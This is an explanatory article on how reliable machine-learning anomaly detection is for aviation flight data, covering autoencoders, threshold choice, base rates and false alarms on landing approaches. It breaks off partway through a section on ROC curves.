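# Reliability of Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection in Aviation: False Alarms, Missed Events and Noisy Data

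## Recorded flight data, landing approaches and the two kinds of error

Anomaly detection in aviation is the automated search of flight records for unusual behaviour that may be unsafe. Airlines have long done this with fixed limits that experts set. Researchers also train machine-learning models, which learn from thousands of past flights what ordinary flight data look like and flag the flights that do not fit. Both methods make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alarm on a flight, or on a moment within a flight, that has no event of the kind sought. A missed event is an event of that kind that the detector does not flag.

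Much of the research concerns the landing approach, mainly because approach and landing account for more than half of all accidents (Kumar Jasra, Gauci and colleagues, *Literature Review of Machine Learning Techniques to Analyse Flight Data*, 2018).

### What an aircraft records and who reads it

Regulators require airliners to carry a flight data recorder that can survive a crash. Many aircraft also have a quick access recorder, which stores flight data so that maintenance staff can easily download it or remove the storage medium. Each measured quantity, such as altitude, airspeed, engine temperature or autopilot mode, is called a parameter. Modern aircraft record anywhere from tens to thousands of parameters, according to Zhao, Li and colleagues (2020) in *An Incremental Clustering Method for Anomaly Detection in Flight Data*. *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), from the US Federal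 Aviation Administration (FAA), describes quick access recorders that can hold more than 2,000. Recorders sample most parameters once a second. That is fairly coarse near the ground, since an aircraft flying at 140 knots covers about 72 metres between samples.

NASA's public dataset, *DASHlink multi-class anomaly classification data*, is an example of the input a model receives. Each landing approach is a grid of 160 seconds by 20 variables, or 3,200 numbers. The variables include airspeed, altitude, flap position, pitch and roll angles, wind speed and the aircraft's deviation from the correct path.

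The European Operators Flight Data Monitoring forum (EOFDM), a voluntary industry group, warns in *Flight Data Monitoring Analysis Techniques and Principles* (2021) that flight data hold very little about other traffic, controllers' instructions, visibility or crew fatigue. Some recorded values are also wrong. A parameter can briefly jump to an absurd value, freeze partway through a flight, or be off by a constant amount. A detector that treats a faulty reading as a real manoeuvre will raise a false alarm.

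Flight data monitoring (FDM) is an airline's routine analysis of the data recorded on its flights. The US programme is called flight operational quality assurance (FOQA). The FAA describes the aim as finding situations that carry extra risk early enough to correct them before an incident or accident. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* gives an example in which a new procedure leads crews to descend so fast that they nearly set off ground-proximity warnings. The airline sees this in its data, changes the procedure, and then checks that descent rates have fallen and that the risk has not moved elsewhere.

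Software on the ground screens the data first, and people review what it finds. The UK CAA guidance describes a team that includes a current or recently retired pilot, who can put the numbers in context, and a technical specialist who knows the engines and systems. Only a "gate-keeper", typically from the pilots' association, may connect an event with the crew that flew it. This restriction matters because FDM is meant to be non-punitive and depends on pilots trusting that it is. Airlines typically compile the data monthly or more often. *Atypicality Analysis Tool Applied to Flight Operations Quality Assurance (FOQA) Data*, by Matthews, Martin and Nurnberger, describes a programme at Southwest Airlines that analysed about 1,600 flights a day from 305 aircraft, with a daily review.

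### The landing approach

At many airports, two radio signals guide an aircraft to the runway. The localizer shows whether the aircraft is left or right of the runway's extended centre line. The glide slope shows whether it is above or below the descent path, which is usually angled at about three degrees. On a three-degree path, an aircraft is 1,000 feet up roughly three nautical miles before touchdown. At a groundspeed of 140 knots, it descends at about 740 feet per minute, so the crew has about 80 seconds left.

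In that time the aircraft has to be slow enough to land and still fast enough to fly. Crews extend the flaps, panels at the back of the wing, so the wing produces enough lift at low speed. They aim for a speed at or a little above the reference landing speed (VREF), which depends on the aircraft's weight and flap setting.

A stabilised approach is one in which the aircraft's speed, path and configuration are within set limits by a set height. Each airline writes its own criteria. A widely known set, in the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation's *Stabilized Approach*, puts the height at 1,000 feet above the airport when the crew must fly by instruments and 500 feet in good visual conditions. The table lists the main limits alongside the relevant variables in NASA's dataset.

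| Element | Recommended limit | Related variable in NASA's data |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Within one "dot" (a mark on the cockpit display) of glide slope and localizer | Glide slope and localizer deviation |
| Speed | From VREF to VREF plus 20 knots | Airspeed, but not VREF |
| Descent rate | No more than 1,000 feet per minute | Altitude, from which one can work it out |
| Configuration | Correct for landing | Flap position, but not landing gear |
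| Engine power | Suited to the configuration and not below the minimum for approach | Average engine speed |

The crew must also have finished its briefings and checklists, which these 20 variables do not show, so even a perfect detector working from them could not check every criterion.

The Flight Safety Foundation calls for an immediate go-around if the approach is not stable at the set height or becomes unstable below it. In a go-around, the crew breaks off the landing, climbs away and usually tries again. The foundation's task force found unstable approaches to be a causal factor in 66% of 76 approach-and-landing accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997. That is a good reason to look for unstable approaches, but we cannot use the figure to estimate how often one leads to an accident or serious incident, because the sample contains no flights that landed without incident.

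### Exceedance detection

The established method of searching flight data is exceedance detection, which flags a flight when a recorded value crosses a limit set by experts. The UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* specifies that these limits come mostly from the aircraft's flight manual and the airline's operating procedures.

Late landing flap is a simple example from the list of events in the UK CAA's *GM2 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*. The software tracks altitude and flap position through the approach and records an event if the aircraft is less than 500 feet above the aerodrome and the flaps are not yet in their landing position. Someone on the flight data monitoring team then looks at the event. An airline may define more than 100 events, according to Kumar Jasra and colleagues, and has to check every flight for all of them.

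Analysts can refine such rules by requiring a condition to last several seconds, so that one bad sample does not trigger an event. They can also grade events by severity. In the FAA's example, an airline might simply count a bank angle of 45 degrees but call the crew about one of 60 degrees. Even so, a crossed limit does not prove that anything went wrong. An aircraft that switches to a parallel runway late in its approach will show a large localizer deviation, although the crew is flying as intended.

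The more serious weakness of exceedance detection is that it finds only what experts thought to look for. A crew might set landing flap at 520 feet, with the speed just inside its upper limit and a descent rate of 980 feet per minute. This approach breaks no single rule, though an experienced pilot might well dislike the combination. The NASA abstract *Discovering Anomalous Aviation Safety Events Using Scalable Data Mining Algorithms* states that exceedance analysis "fails to discover previously unknown aviation safety incidents".

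FDM can also catch problems whose causes nobody had listed. EOFDM advises airlines to start with broad rules aimed at bad outcomes, such as one that flags any landing on which the aircraft nears the end of the runway too fast. Airlines also keep measurements from all their flights and watch for shifts in the distributions. Both methods still require somebody to choose which outcomes or measurements to monitor.

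Learned detectors reduce that dependence. They don't need a list of forbidden values because they score each flight by how poorly it matches the patterns in past data. An autoencoder, for instance, does this by trying to rebuild the flight from a compressed version. In *Active Learning with Rationales for Identifying Operationally Significant Anomalies in Aviation*, Sharma, Das and colleagues consider detectors that learn without labels better than rules at capturing unknown safety events. However, "unusual" is a much vaguer criterion than "flaps not set by 500 feet".

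### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 approaches, and experts who have studied all of them agree that 20 had late landing flap. These counts are invented:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Event (20)** | 16 | 4 missed events |
| **No event (980)** | 49 false alarms | 931 |

Recall is the share of real events that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The miss rate is the remainder, 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real events, 16 of 65, or about 25%.

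People easily confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false. In this example, the false-alarm rate is 5%, but 75% of alarms are false. Both figures describe the same 49 false alarms, and they differ so much because events are rare, with a base rate of only 2%. At 1,600 flights a day, a 5% false-alarm rate would give analysts about 80 false alarms daily.

Most learned detectors give each flight a score and raise an alarm above some threshold, so changing the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. With a higher threshold, the detector in the example might raise 10 false alarms instead of 49 but find only 11 of the 20 events, which would raise precision to 52% and lower recall to 55%. Whether that is an improvement depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

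All four measures depend on how the test defines an event. If the detector flags an approach flown much too fast but with the flaps set on time, the flag is a false alarm in a test for late flaps but a correct detection in a test for unstable approaches.

Missed events are also harder to count than false alarms. The FDM team reviews the alarms and so finds the false ones, but nobody routinely studies the flights that raised none. EOFDM suggests testing a new rule on flights where the event is known to have happened, found by searching old occurrence reports. This helps to reveal misses, but only of events that somebody noticed and reported. EOFDM also recommends a control set of flights without the event, preferably including some manoeuvres that might trigger the rule by mistake.

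### Rare flights and risky flights

A flight can be statistically rare but safe. *Autoencoding Features for Aviation Machine Learning Problems* (2020), a study of flight tracks, gives several examples. Some tracks stood out only because the altitude or speed data were noisy, or because data were missing. Another had no take-off or landing roll, and aviation experts thought that the aircraft's transponder, the radio unit that reports its identity and altitude, may have been undergoing a test at a service base at Van Nuys Airport in California. Finding such tracks helps people who maintain the data, but not those looking for unsafe flying.

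An operationally significant anomaly is an unusual pattern that also matters for safety. One example is late flap extension on final approach, which is among the anomalies experts identified in the NASA data used to test the models in *Improving Variational Autoencoder using Random Fourier Transformation* (Akbari Asanjan, Memarzadeh and colleagues, 2026). The experts judged that it matters because they know how aircraft are flown, and a model trained only on unlabelled flights is not given that judgement.

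In the method of Zhao and colleagues, the user chooses in advance what percentage of the historical data to treat as outliers. If the user chooses 1%, the method flags 1% of the records, even if every one of those flights was safe. Airline safety experts then review the results and decide which outliers deserve attention.

A model can also miss a hazard that is common in its training data, which is arguably more worrying. If most of the training flights followed the procedure that had crews descending too fast, the model would classify fast descents as normal and raise no alarm. A fixed limit on descent rate would work better here.

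Fixed limits do not measure risk directly either. EOFDM points out that landing too fast poses no immediate risk if the runway is far longer than the aircraft needs. Someone has to look at the whole situation before calling an event dangerous, whichever method found it.

### Who receives the alarm, and how soon

In FDM the alarm goes to an analyst after the flight, usually days or weeks later. A false alarm takes some of the analyst's time, and too many make the real events hard to find. A missed event is a lost chance to learn, but a hazard that affects many flights can often be caught on another one. The FAA notes that combined data from many flights have proved more valuable for finding systemic problems than the details of a single flight. Faster processing does not by itself change the effects of these errors. Memarzadeh, Matthews and Weckler, in *Anomaly Detection in Flight Operational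 Data Using Deep Learning*, describe a NASA prototype that reads streaming radar tracks and reports anomalies such as an unusually short turn towards the runway. It waits until the aircraft has landed, so its reports are still for the analyst.

A pilot or controller who receives an alarm during a flight may have only seconds to respond and little opportunity to investigate. Aircraft already carry rule-based alarms of this kind, such as the ground-proximity warning that calls out "sink rate" or "pull up". A false alarm can distract the crew at a busy moment or cause a needless go-around, and people may learn to ignore a system that repeatedly gives false alarms. If the system misses an event, the crew must notice the danger unaided, and the aircraft may crash before the problem can be caught on a later flight. Evidence that a detector is good enough for monthly reviews is therefore weak evidence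 that it is good enough for a cockpit.

Some systems use sensor data, such as radar returns or camera images, to detect other aircraft or identify their type, whether or not those aircraft are flying unusually. The output may go to another program without a person checking it first. A false alarm could make a drone swerve to avoid an aircraft that does not exist, while a miss could leave it on a collision course. The system can also detect a real aircraft but get its type wrong, and the two-by-two table has no cell for that error.

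## How a sequence model turns a flight into an alarm

A sequence model takes in measurements in time order and learns how they normally change together. The software cuts a recorded flight into windows, scales the variables, computes a score for each window and compares that score with a threshold. It may then wait for several high scores in a row before raising an alarm. Errors can enter at every step, including the windowing and scaling done before the model runs.

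### Cutting and scaling the data

A window is a fixed-length run of consecutive measurements. For landing approaches, NASA's researchers take one 160-second window from each flight. Memarzadeh, Matthews and colleagues report in *Novel Active Learning Framework for Anomaly Detection in Aviation* that this window ends a few seconds after the aircraft descends through 500 feet. An aircraft descending at 740 feet per minute takes only about 40 seconds to get from 1,000 feet to 500, so most of its window covers flight above 1,000 feet. The model receives almost no data from below 500 feet and cannot detect a problem that begins there.

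Other detectors slide a much shorter window along the flight. *Using LSTM Encoder-Decoder Algorithm for Detecting Anomalous ADS-B Messages* (Habler and Shabtai, 2017) uses windows of 15 ADS-B messages, the radio messages in which aircraft broadcast their own position, speed and altitude. A sliding window gives many scores per flight, which helps to show when something went wrong, but each score is based on less of the flight's history.

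The variables also need a common scale. If a model is wrong by 50 feet in altitude and 5 degrees in pitch, the squared errors are 2,500 and 25, so altitude dominates the score even though the pitch error is much more serious. Nanduri and Sherry, in *Anomaly Detection in Aircraft Data Using Recurrent Neural Networks (RNN)*, avoid this by rescaling the data to run from 0 to 1. Usually this is done by subtracting a variable's lowest value and dividing by its range. If altitude ranges over 2,000 feet and pitch over 20 degrees, the errors become 0.025 and 0.25, and the squared pitch error is 100 times the squared altitude error.

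This kind of scaling is sensitive to bad data. One faulty altitude reading of 65,000 feet would squeeze every genuine approach into about 3% of the scale, so real altitude errors would hardly affect the score. Analysts therefore have to remove absurd values before scaling the data.

### Forecasting the next value

One family of models scores a flight by how far its measurements are from the model's forecast. These models are usually recurrent networks, which process the flight one time step after another. At each step, the network combines the new measurements with numbers carried over from the previous step, which act as its memory of the flight so far. Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) addresses this by adding a memory cell and learned gates, which control how much old content the cell keeps, how much new information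 enters it and how much it passes on. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler version with fewer gates.

Nanduri and Sherry trained both kinds on simulated approaches of a Boeing 777 to San Francisco. Their networks take in 21 variables over the previous 30, 60 or 90 time steps and forecast all 21 for the next step. The score is the error between the forecast and the recorded values. If an aircraft passes 1,000 feet while descending steadily at 12 feet per second, a good forecast for one second later is 988 feet. A recorded value of 987 feet gives a small error, and 1,000 feet, which means the aircraft has levelled off, gives a larger one.

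The score is available as soon as the next measurement arrives, so Nanduri and Sherry consider the method suitable for use on the flight deck. However, a short-range forecast partly follows the flight being checked. An aircraft holding a steady speed 30 knots above normal is easy to forecast, because its speed a second from now will be about the same. The networks did flag a simulated approach flown at very high speed, so steady deviations are not always missed, but the method is better suited to abrupt changes.

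### Rebuilding the flight

An autoencoder takes in a whole window of flight data and tries to reproduce it. An encoder reduces the window to a short code, and a decoder rebuilds the window from that code. In the models of landing approaches that Memarzadeh and colleagues describe, the window has about 3,000 numbers and the code has 256. The network can rebuild a flight well from so few numbers only by using regularities in the data, such as the way airspeed falls as the flaps extend. When a flight breaks those regularities, the network usually rebuilds it inaccurately.

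The usual score is the mean squared reconstruction error:

score = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is a recorded number, x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt one, and n is how many numbers the window contains. Because the score is an average, it dilutes short events. Suppose a window contains 3,200 numbers and the model rebuilds them all perfectly, except that one variable is off by half its full range for five seconds. The score is about 0.0004, the same as for an unremarkable flight in which every variable is off by 2% of its range throughout the window.

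Researchers also use other error measures. *Anomaly Detection for Electro-Hydrostatic Actuators using LSTM Autoencoder* (2026), on devices that move aircraft control surfaces, uses the absolute error instead of the squared error, partly because it reacts less to occasional large spikes. That should reduce false alarms from bad readings, but it will also give less weight to real events that are brief. *Assesing the Viability of Unsupervised Learning with Autoencoders for Predictive Maintenance* (2026), on helicopter engines, describes a score that accounts for the tendency of errors in different sensors to rise and fall together.

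An LSTM is a network component, not a type of anomaly score. Habler and Shabtai use LSTMs as the encoder and decoder, so their detector is an autoencoder, even though Nanduri and Sherry's forecaster uses the same kind of network.

### NASA's convolutional variational autoencoder

Memarzadeh, Matthews and colleagues (2020) developed an autoencoder called the CVAE in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Flight Data Using Convolutional Variational Auto-Encoder*. Its convolutional layers slide small learned filters along the time axis, each responding to a short pattern such as a sudden drop in speed. Their 2020 talk of the same title gives filter widths of three, five and seven steps, or the same number of seconds at one sample a second. Later layers combine the filters' outputs into longer patterns. The researchers preferred convolutions to recurrent networks mainly because convolutions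 train faster.

For take-off data, the variables were also sorted into five groups: roll, altitude, pitch, speed and yaw. Each group has its own encoder and decoder, but all five share one code, so the model can still learn how groups such as pitch and speed normally change together.

"Variational" refers to the code. An ordinary autoencoder turns a flight into one fixed list of numbers. A variational one gives each number in the code a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, draws a random value from that distribution, and rebuilds the flight from the draw. Training makes this objective as large as possible:

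J = E[log p(x | z)] − β × KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here x is the recorded window, z is the code, and q(z | x) is the distribution of codes that the encoder produces for that window. The first term is reconstruction fidelity, the average log-probability that the decoder assigns to the recorded data given codes drawn from q. It rises as the reconstructed flight gets closer to the recorded one.

The second term is a penalty. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. It compares the encoder's distribution with a fixed one called the prior, p(z), which is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each number in the code. The divergence for each number is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). An encoder that always produced the prior would have no penalty, but its codes would contain no information about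 the flight. If the encoder gives a flight a precise position of its own, such as μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 for one number, the divergence for that number is about 3.8.

The weight β sets the size of the penalty. With β at 0.001, the penalty for this precise position is only 0.004, so the network can store details peculiar to individual flights. With β at 0.5, the penalty is 1.9, and the network keeps mostly to patterns that many flights share. After training, the anomaly score is just the squared reconstruction error, without the penalty.

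### Adding a few labels

Neither forecasting nor reconstruction requires anyone to say which flights were unsafe. Semi-supervised models use a few such labels along with many unlabelled flights. NASA's version is RESAD, short for Robust and Explainable Semi-supervised Anomaly Detection. Memarzadeh and colleagues give its objective as a weighted sum of three parts:

objective = w_c × classification + w_e × arrangement of the codes + w_r × reconstruction

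The classification part uses only the labelled flights and measures how well a classifier uses the codes to assign each flight to the right class: nominal, speed anomaly, path anomaly or control anomaly (late flaps). The reconstruction part uses all the flights, as in an autoencoder.

The middle part spreads the known labels to similar flights, so one label can affect how the model treats many flights that no expert has studied. For each pair of flights, the software calculates how similar their codes are and turns the similarities into probabilities of stepping from one flight to another. It then uses these probabilities to pass the known labels between flights until every unlabelled flight has an estimated class. Training pushes flights of the same class into a compact cluster and drives the probability of stepping between classes towards zero.

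The labels give the detector some information about which unusual flights matter, but its classifier has a fixed list of classes. Memarzadeh and colleagues warn that fully supervised models usually classify a new kind of event as nominal or as a known type of anomaly, and RESAD's classifier could make the same mistake. With a related semi-supervised model, they found that the flights with the least certain classifications formed a separate central cluster. Experts can review some of those flights next and add any new classes they find.

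"Semi-supervised" has another meaning in this literature. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) uses it for detectors trained only on normal data.

### Kernel and clustering methods

Some older detectors use kernel methods instead of forecasting or rebuilding the flight. These methods calculate the similarity between pairs of flights, draw a boundary around most of the training data, and treat any flight outside it as an anomaly. NASA's Multiple Kernel Anomaly Detection combines one similarity measure for continuous variables, such as airspeed, with another for discrete ones, such as switch positions. Training on ten times as many flights requires about 100 times as many comparisons, which limits the amount of training data.

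Clustering methods align flights on a common event, such as touchdown, group similar ones and flag those far from any group. Nanduri and Sherry note that both kinds of method have missed short anomalies in past studies, possibly because they compress the data beforehand and lose brief details.

### Setting the threshold

A score by itself is not an alarm. In their CVAE, Memarzadeh and colleagues set the threshold from the scores' own distribution:

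threshold = mean score + α × standard deviation of the scores

*Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same rule to simulated jet-engine data and suggests 2.5 as a possible multiplier.

An invented example shows the effect of α. Suppose the training flights have a mean score of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. The detector scores 12 new approaches. Eight are ordinary, with scores of 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 15 and 19. The other four contain real events and score 13, 17, 21 and 30.

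| α | Threshold | False alarms (of 8 ordinary approaches) | Missed events (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 22 | 0 | 3 |

Each increase in α removes one false alarm and adds one miss. No value of α separates the events from the ordinary approaches, because two ordinary approaches scored higher than the event that scored 13. Catching that event without flagging those two would require a model that scores flights better.

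Under this rule, the false-alarm rate depends on how the scores are distributed. If they followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of ordinary flights would exceed the threshold at α = 2. Squared errors tend to have a long upper tail, which can raise that share. On the data used to calculate the mean and standard deviation, it can be as high as 1/(1 + α²), or 20% at α = 2.

A percentile gives more direct control over the false alarm rate. Habler and Shabtai set their threshold at the score that 95% of windows from ordinary flights stay below, so they accept false alarms on about 5% of such windows. This doesn't guarantee any level of recall, because they chose the threshold without using anomalies. The work on actuators mentions setting the threshold at the highest error found in normal data. That gives no false alarms on the data used to set it, but a single odd recording can push the threshold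 far too high.

All of these rules assume that future scores will resemble past ones. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) warns that a changing system can shift the scores and make a fixed threshold unreliable. Its method retrains the model monthly, starts the threshold at the 98th percentile and then adjusts it using extreme value theory, the statistics of rare high values. An airline that changes its approach procedures might need something similar. However, if safety gradually declined and scores rose, the threshold could rise with them and the decline could go undetected.

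### Waiting for several windows

Some detectors raise an alarm only if several successive windows exceed the threshold. Habler and Shabtai tried this with 5, 10 and 15 windows. On six flight routes, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0.20% to 8.70% with five windows and from 0.05% to 1.28% with fifteen. They still detected every false-data attack they had inserted, but each attack lasted 70 messages. A shorter event might not have produced enough high scores in a row.

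Requiring several consecutive windows to exceed the threshold helps much less than it would if the windows were independent, because neighbouring windows share most of their data. If 5% of windows exceeded the threshold independently, five in a row would happen about three times in ten million. But when a 15-message window moves forward one message at a time, a single corrupt message appears in 15 successive windows, so one bad enough reading could satisfy even the strictest version of the rule. The rule works better against scores that briefly drift over the threshold than against large glitches.

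Waiting for several high scores in a row also delays the alarm. If an approach detector scores a new window every second, a rule requiring 15 successive high scores delays the alarm by 14 seconds after the first one. An aircraft descending at 740 feet per minute loses about 170 feet in that time.

The first high score can also be delayed. Habler and Shabtai's detector reacted to abrupt changes within one message. When they altered the reported altitude by another 400 feet with each message, the detector took 26 to 37 messages on average to react, and by then the reported altitude was wrong by more than 10,000 feet.

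An alarm doesn't show what happened on the flight. NASA's radar-track prototype gave almost the same score, about 341 and 344, to one flight that Memarzadeh and colleagues label a short turn to final approach and another they label a possible misalignment with the runway.

### Anomalies in the training data

Any learned model treats a hazard as normal if it is common in the training data. A flexible enough model can also learn to reconstruct the rare anomalies in that data, so similar flights later get low anomaly scores.

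Memarzadeh and colleagues showed this with 30,000 ordinary take-offs and 1,000 in which the airspeed dropped abnormally. To keep the test simple, they used only the airspeed and a code of two numbers. With β at 0.001, the CVAE rebuilt the abnormal take-offs about as well as the ordinary ones, which made them hard to detect. With β at 0.5, it learned mainly the common pattern and rebuilt the abnormal take-offs badly, so they were easier to detect.

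A low β can work better than a high one. On a Yahoo web-traffic dataset, 0.001 worked best because the normal patterns varied so much. Someone has to choose the value for each dataset. Choosing it by comparing detection results, as the NASA team did, requires known anomalies, so a method that trains without labels may still need some for tuning.

Anomalies in the training data also distort the threshold. In the earlier example, suppose 5% of the training flights were anomalies that scored 40 each. The mean would rise from 10 to 11.5 and the standard deviation from 4 to about 7.6, so the threshold at α = 2 would rise from 18 to about 27. The detector would then find only one of the four events instead of two, even though the model had not learned to rebuild any of them.

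Training only on nominal flights avoids both problems, and in NASA's tests it greatly improved precision and recall. But someone must first identify the nominal flights, which brings back much of the labelling work that unsupervised learning was meant to avoid. The spacecraft method filters out statistical outliers automatically before training. This takes less work, but it can also discard rare but safe flights, and the model may later raise false alarms on similar flights.

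### Anomalies that the model rebuilds well

An autoencoder trained on clean data can still give a dangerous flight a low anomaly score, because it learns the relationships between variables and such a flight can preserve them.

If the training data contains only approaches flown at 120 to 160 knots, with two airspeed sensors that always agree, an autoencoder can compress each pair of readings into one number by learning that the two are equal. It may then perfectly reconstruct a reading of 220 knots on both sensors, although no training approach was nearly that fast. Readings of 140 and 150 knots would give a much larger error because they break the learned relationship. A plain speed limit would catch the 220-knot approach, which is a good reason to keep running exceedance detection alongside a learned model.

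Bouman and Heskes prove that this can happen. For a linear autoencoder, which can only add up weighted inputs, the perfectly rebuilt points form a flat surface that extends without limit, so a point on it can be arbitrarily far from all the training data and still have zero reconstruction error. They prove the same for a simple non-linear network whose training data lie on a diagonal line, much like the two sensors' readings. In experiments with more complicated two-dimensional data, they also found regions far from the training points where the error was close to zero.

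Their experiments show that a low score does not prove a flight was normal. They used artificial datasets and images, so we cannot estimate from them how often an autoencoder would miss a real unsafe approach in this way. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing detectors of unfamiliar data, also cautions against reading reconstruction error as a calibrated probability of abnormality, so a flight that scores 20 is not necessarily twice as likely to be abnormal as one that scores 10.

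### Slow variation before fast variation

Neural networks tend to learn slow variation early in training and fast variation later, if at all. Researchers call this spectral bias. On a landing approach, the steady loss of altitude is slow variation, and a two-second pitch movement is fast. Akbari Asanjan and colleagues demonstrate the effect with an artificial curve, the sum of sin(x), sin(3x) and sin(5x). An ordinary network fits the slow part of the curve first and learns the rest gradually.

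An autoencoder that has learned only slow variation can miss brief anomalies. It reconstructs a sudden pitch movement badly and so gives it a larger error, but it also smooths away the small, quick corrections that pilots make on ordinary approaches. Ordinary flights therefore have substantial errors too, and a brief anomaly may not stand out. In the late-flap test, Akbari Asanjan and colleagues found that a plain autoencoder behaved much the same on nominal and anomalous flights for almost every variable.

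They address this by transforming the data with random Fourier features before the autoencoder receives them:

γ(x) = [cos(2πb₁·x), sin(2πb₁·x), …, cos(2πbₘ·x), sin(2πbₘ·x)]

Here x is the list of measurements at one moment, and each b is a list of random weights that stays fixed during training. The software multiplies each measurement by its weight, adds the products, and takes the cosine and sine of the sum. In the NASA study, this turned 10 variables into 64 features.

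The transformation makes small differences larger. If the scaled pitch angle moves from 0.50 to 0.52, which is 2% of its range, a weight of 10 makes the cosine feature fall from 1 to about 0.31 and the sine feature rise from 0 to about 0.95. The change is then much easier for the network to detect. Other weights produce slower waves that preserve the broad trend, so the network can learn both coarse and fine structure. The transformation also enlarges sensor noise of that size, so the benefit depends on the small differences being real.

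On the artificial curve, the network with these features learned slow and fast variation at the same time. In the test on speed anomalies in flight data, the features helped a plain autoencoder learn fast variation, but it still learned slow variation poorly. Precision and recall rose for all three anomaly types, although most speed anomalies still went undetected. The researchers found no consistent benefit from adjusting the weights during training instead of leaving them random.

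## Why rare events make alarms unreliable

In the earlier example of 1,000 approaches, events were so rare that three quarters of the alarms were false, even though the false-alarm rate was only 5%. A detector's recall, its false-alarm rate and the base rate of events determine what share of its alarms will be real.

### From recall to precision

Write r for recall, f for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate. Among N approaches, bN contain an event, and the detector flags r × bN of them. The other (1 − b)N contain no event, and the detector flags f × (1 − b)N of those. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms gives precision, and N cancels:

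precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

Bayes' rule converts recall, the probability of an alarm given an event, into the probability of an event given an alarm, which is what an analyst responding to an alarm needs to know.

In an invented example, a detector with 80% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate examines two sets of 100,000 approaches. The first set contains 500 events. In the second, a third of the flights have events, as in some test sets.

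| | 500 events | 33,333 events |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 400 | 26,667 |
| False alarms | 1,990 | 1,333 |
| Precision | 17% | 95% |

The detector is the same in both columns, so an airline that reads of 95% precision on a test set has to recalculate the figure for its own base rate. The new figure still assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate will be the same on the airline's flights, which may be optimistic if the test events were unusually obvious.

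To raise precision to 50% with 500 events, false alarms must fall to 400, the number of correct alarms. That is a false-alarm rate of 400 in 99,500, or about 0.4%, a fifth of the original rate. A precision of 90% would require a rate of about 0.045%. Better recall hardly helps. A detector that found all 500 events at the original false-alarm rate would have a precision of only 20%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same argument about computer security. Axelsson assumed a million log records a day, 20 of them produced by intruders. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is 66% if the detector catches every intruder record and 58% if it catches 70% of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, precision is at most about 2%.

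The absence of an alarm is much less reliable than it looks. In the example with 500 events, 99.9% of the approaches without an alarm are free of events, but so are 99.5% of all approaches. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because the detector classifies 97.9% of approaches correctly, while one that never raised an alarm would be correct for 99.5%.

### How rare the events are

Unstable approaches are fairly common. FlightGlobal, citing data from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, reported around 10 to 15 per 1,000 operations through 2018 and 2019. The rate rose to about 28 in April 2020 and 37 in May, when the pandemic had cut traffic sharply. The Flight Safety Foundation cites studies by Airbus and the FAA that found a rate of 3–4% of approaches, or 30 to 40 per 1,000. Differing definitions may explain some of the gap between these estimates.

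Go-arounds are rarer. Figuet, Koelle and colleagues, in *Analysing the Impact of Go-Around Occurrences at Large European Airports*, found 20,196 in 6.7 million landing trajectories, or 0.3%. In the *Large Landing Trajectory Data Set for Go-Around Analysis* (2022), which covers 176 airports, the rate is about 0.37%.

Accidents are rarer by several orders of magnitude. IATA (2026) reports ten-year averages of 48 accidents a year and 1.31 per million flights, which implies roughly 366 million flights from 2016 to 2025. IATA also counts 98 accidents in that period in which an aircraft left the runway, or about 0.27 per million flights.

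The table applies the invented detector, with its 80% recall and 2% false-alarm rate, to these base rates.

| Event | Base rate | Precision | False-alarm rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable approach, 2018–2019 | 1–1.5% | 29–38% | 0.8–1.2% |
| Unstable approach, May 2020 | 3.7% | 61% | 3.1% |
| Go-around | 0.3% | 11% | 0.24% |
| Runway-excursion accident | 0.27 per million | about 1 in 93,000 | about 1 in 4.7 million |

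A monthly review could use the detector to find unstable approaches, though most of its alarms would be false in a normal year. Its precision would have risen sharply in May 2020 only because more crews were flying unstable approaches.

An airline with 1,600 flights a day would expect about one runway excursion accident every six years, so it would have too few accidents of its own to train or test a detector. This is a good reason to look for precursors, such as unstable approaches, instead.

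Go-arounds are easy to find in the data, but most bad approaches don't end in one. *Improving Pilot Go-Around Decision Making and Outcomes* (2024), from the US Commercial Aviation Safety Team, reports that crews go around from fewer than 5% of unstable approaches, and from 18% of the most egregious ones. If researchers labelled only go-arounds as events, a correct alarm for an unstable approach would usually be counted as false.

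Predicting go-arounds is also hard. *On the Statistics and Predictability of Go-Arounds* (2011) discusses training a model on roughly equal numbers of go-arounds and ordinary approaches, a common response to rare events. This gives the model more examples to learn from, but it still cannot distinguish flights whose recorded features look alike. The study concluded that it was not possible to predict go-arounds while keeping false positives low.

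### ROC and precision-recall curves

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It starts at 0% on both axes, where the threshold is too high for any alarm, and ends at 100% on both, where the detector flags everything. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen event scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary flight, so it is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0.5 for random scores.

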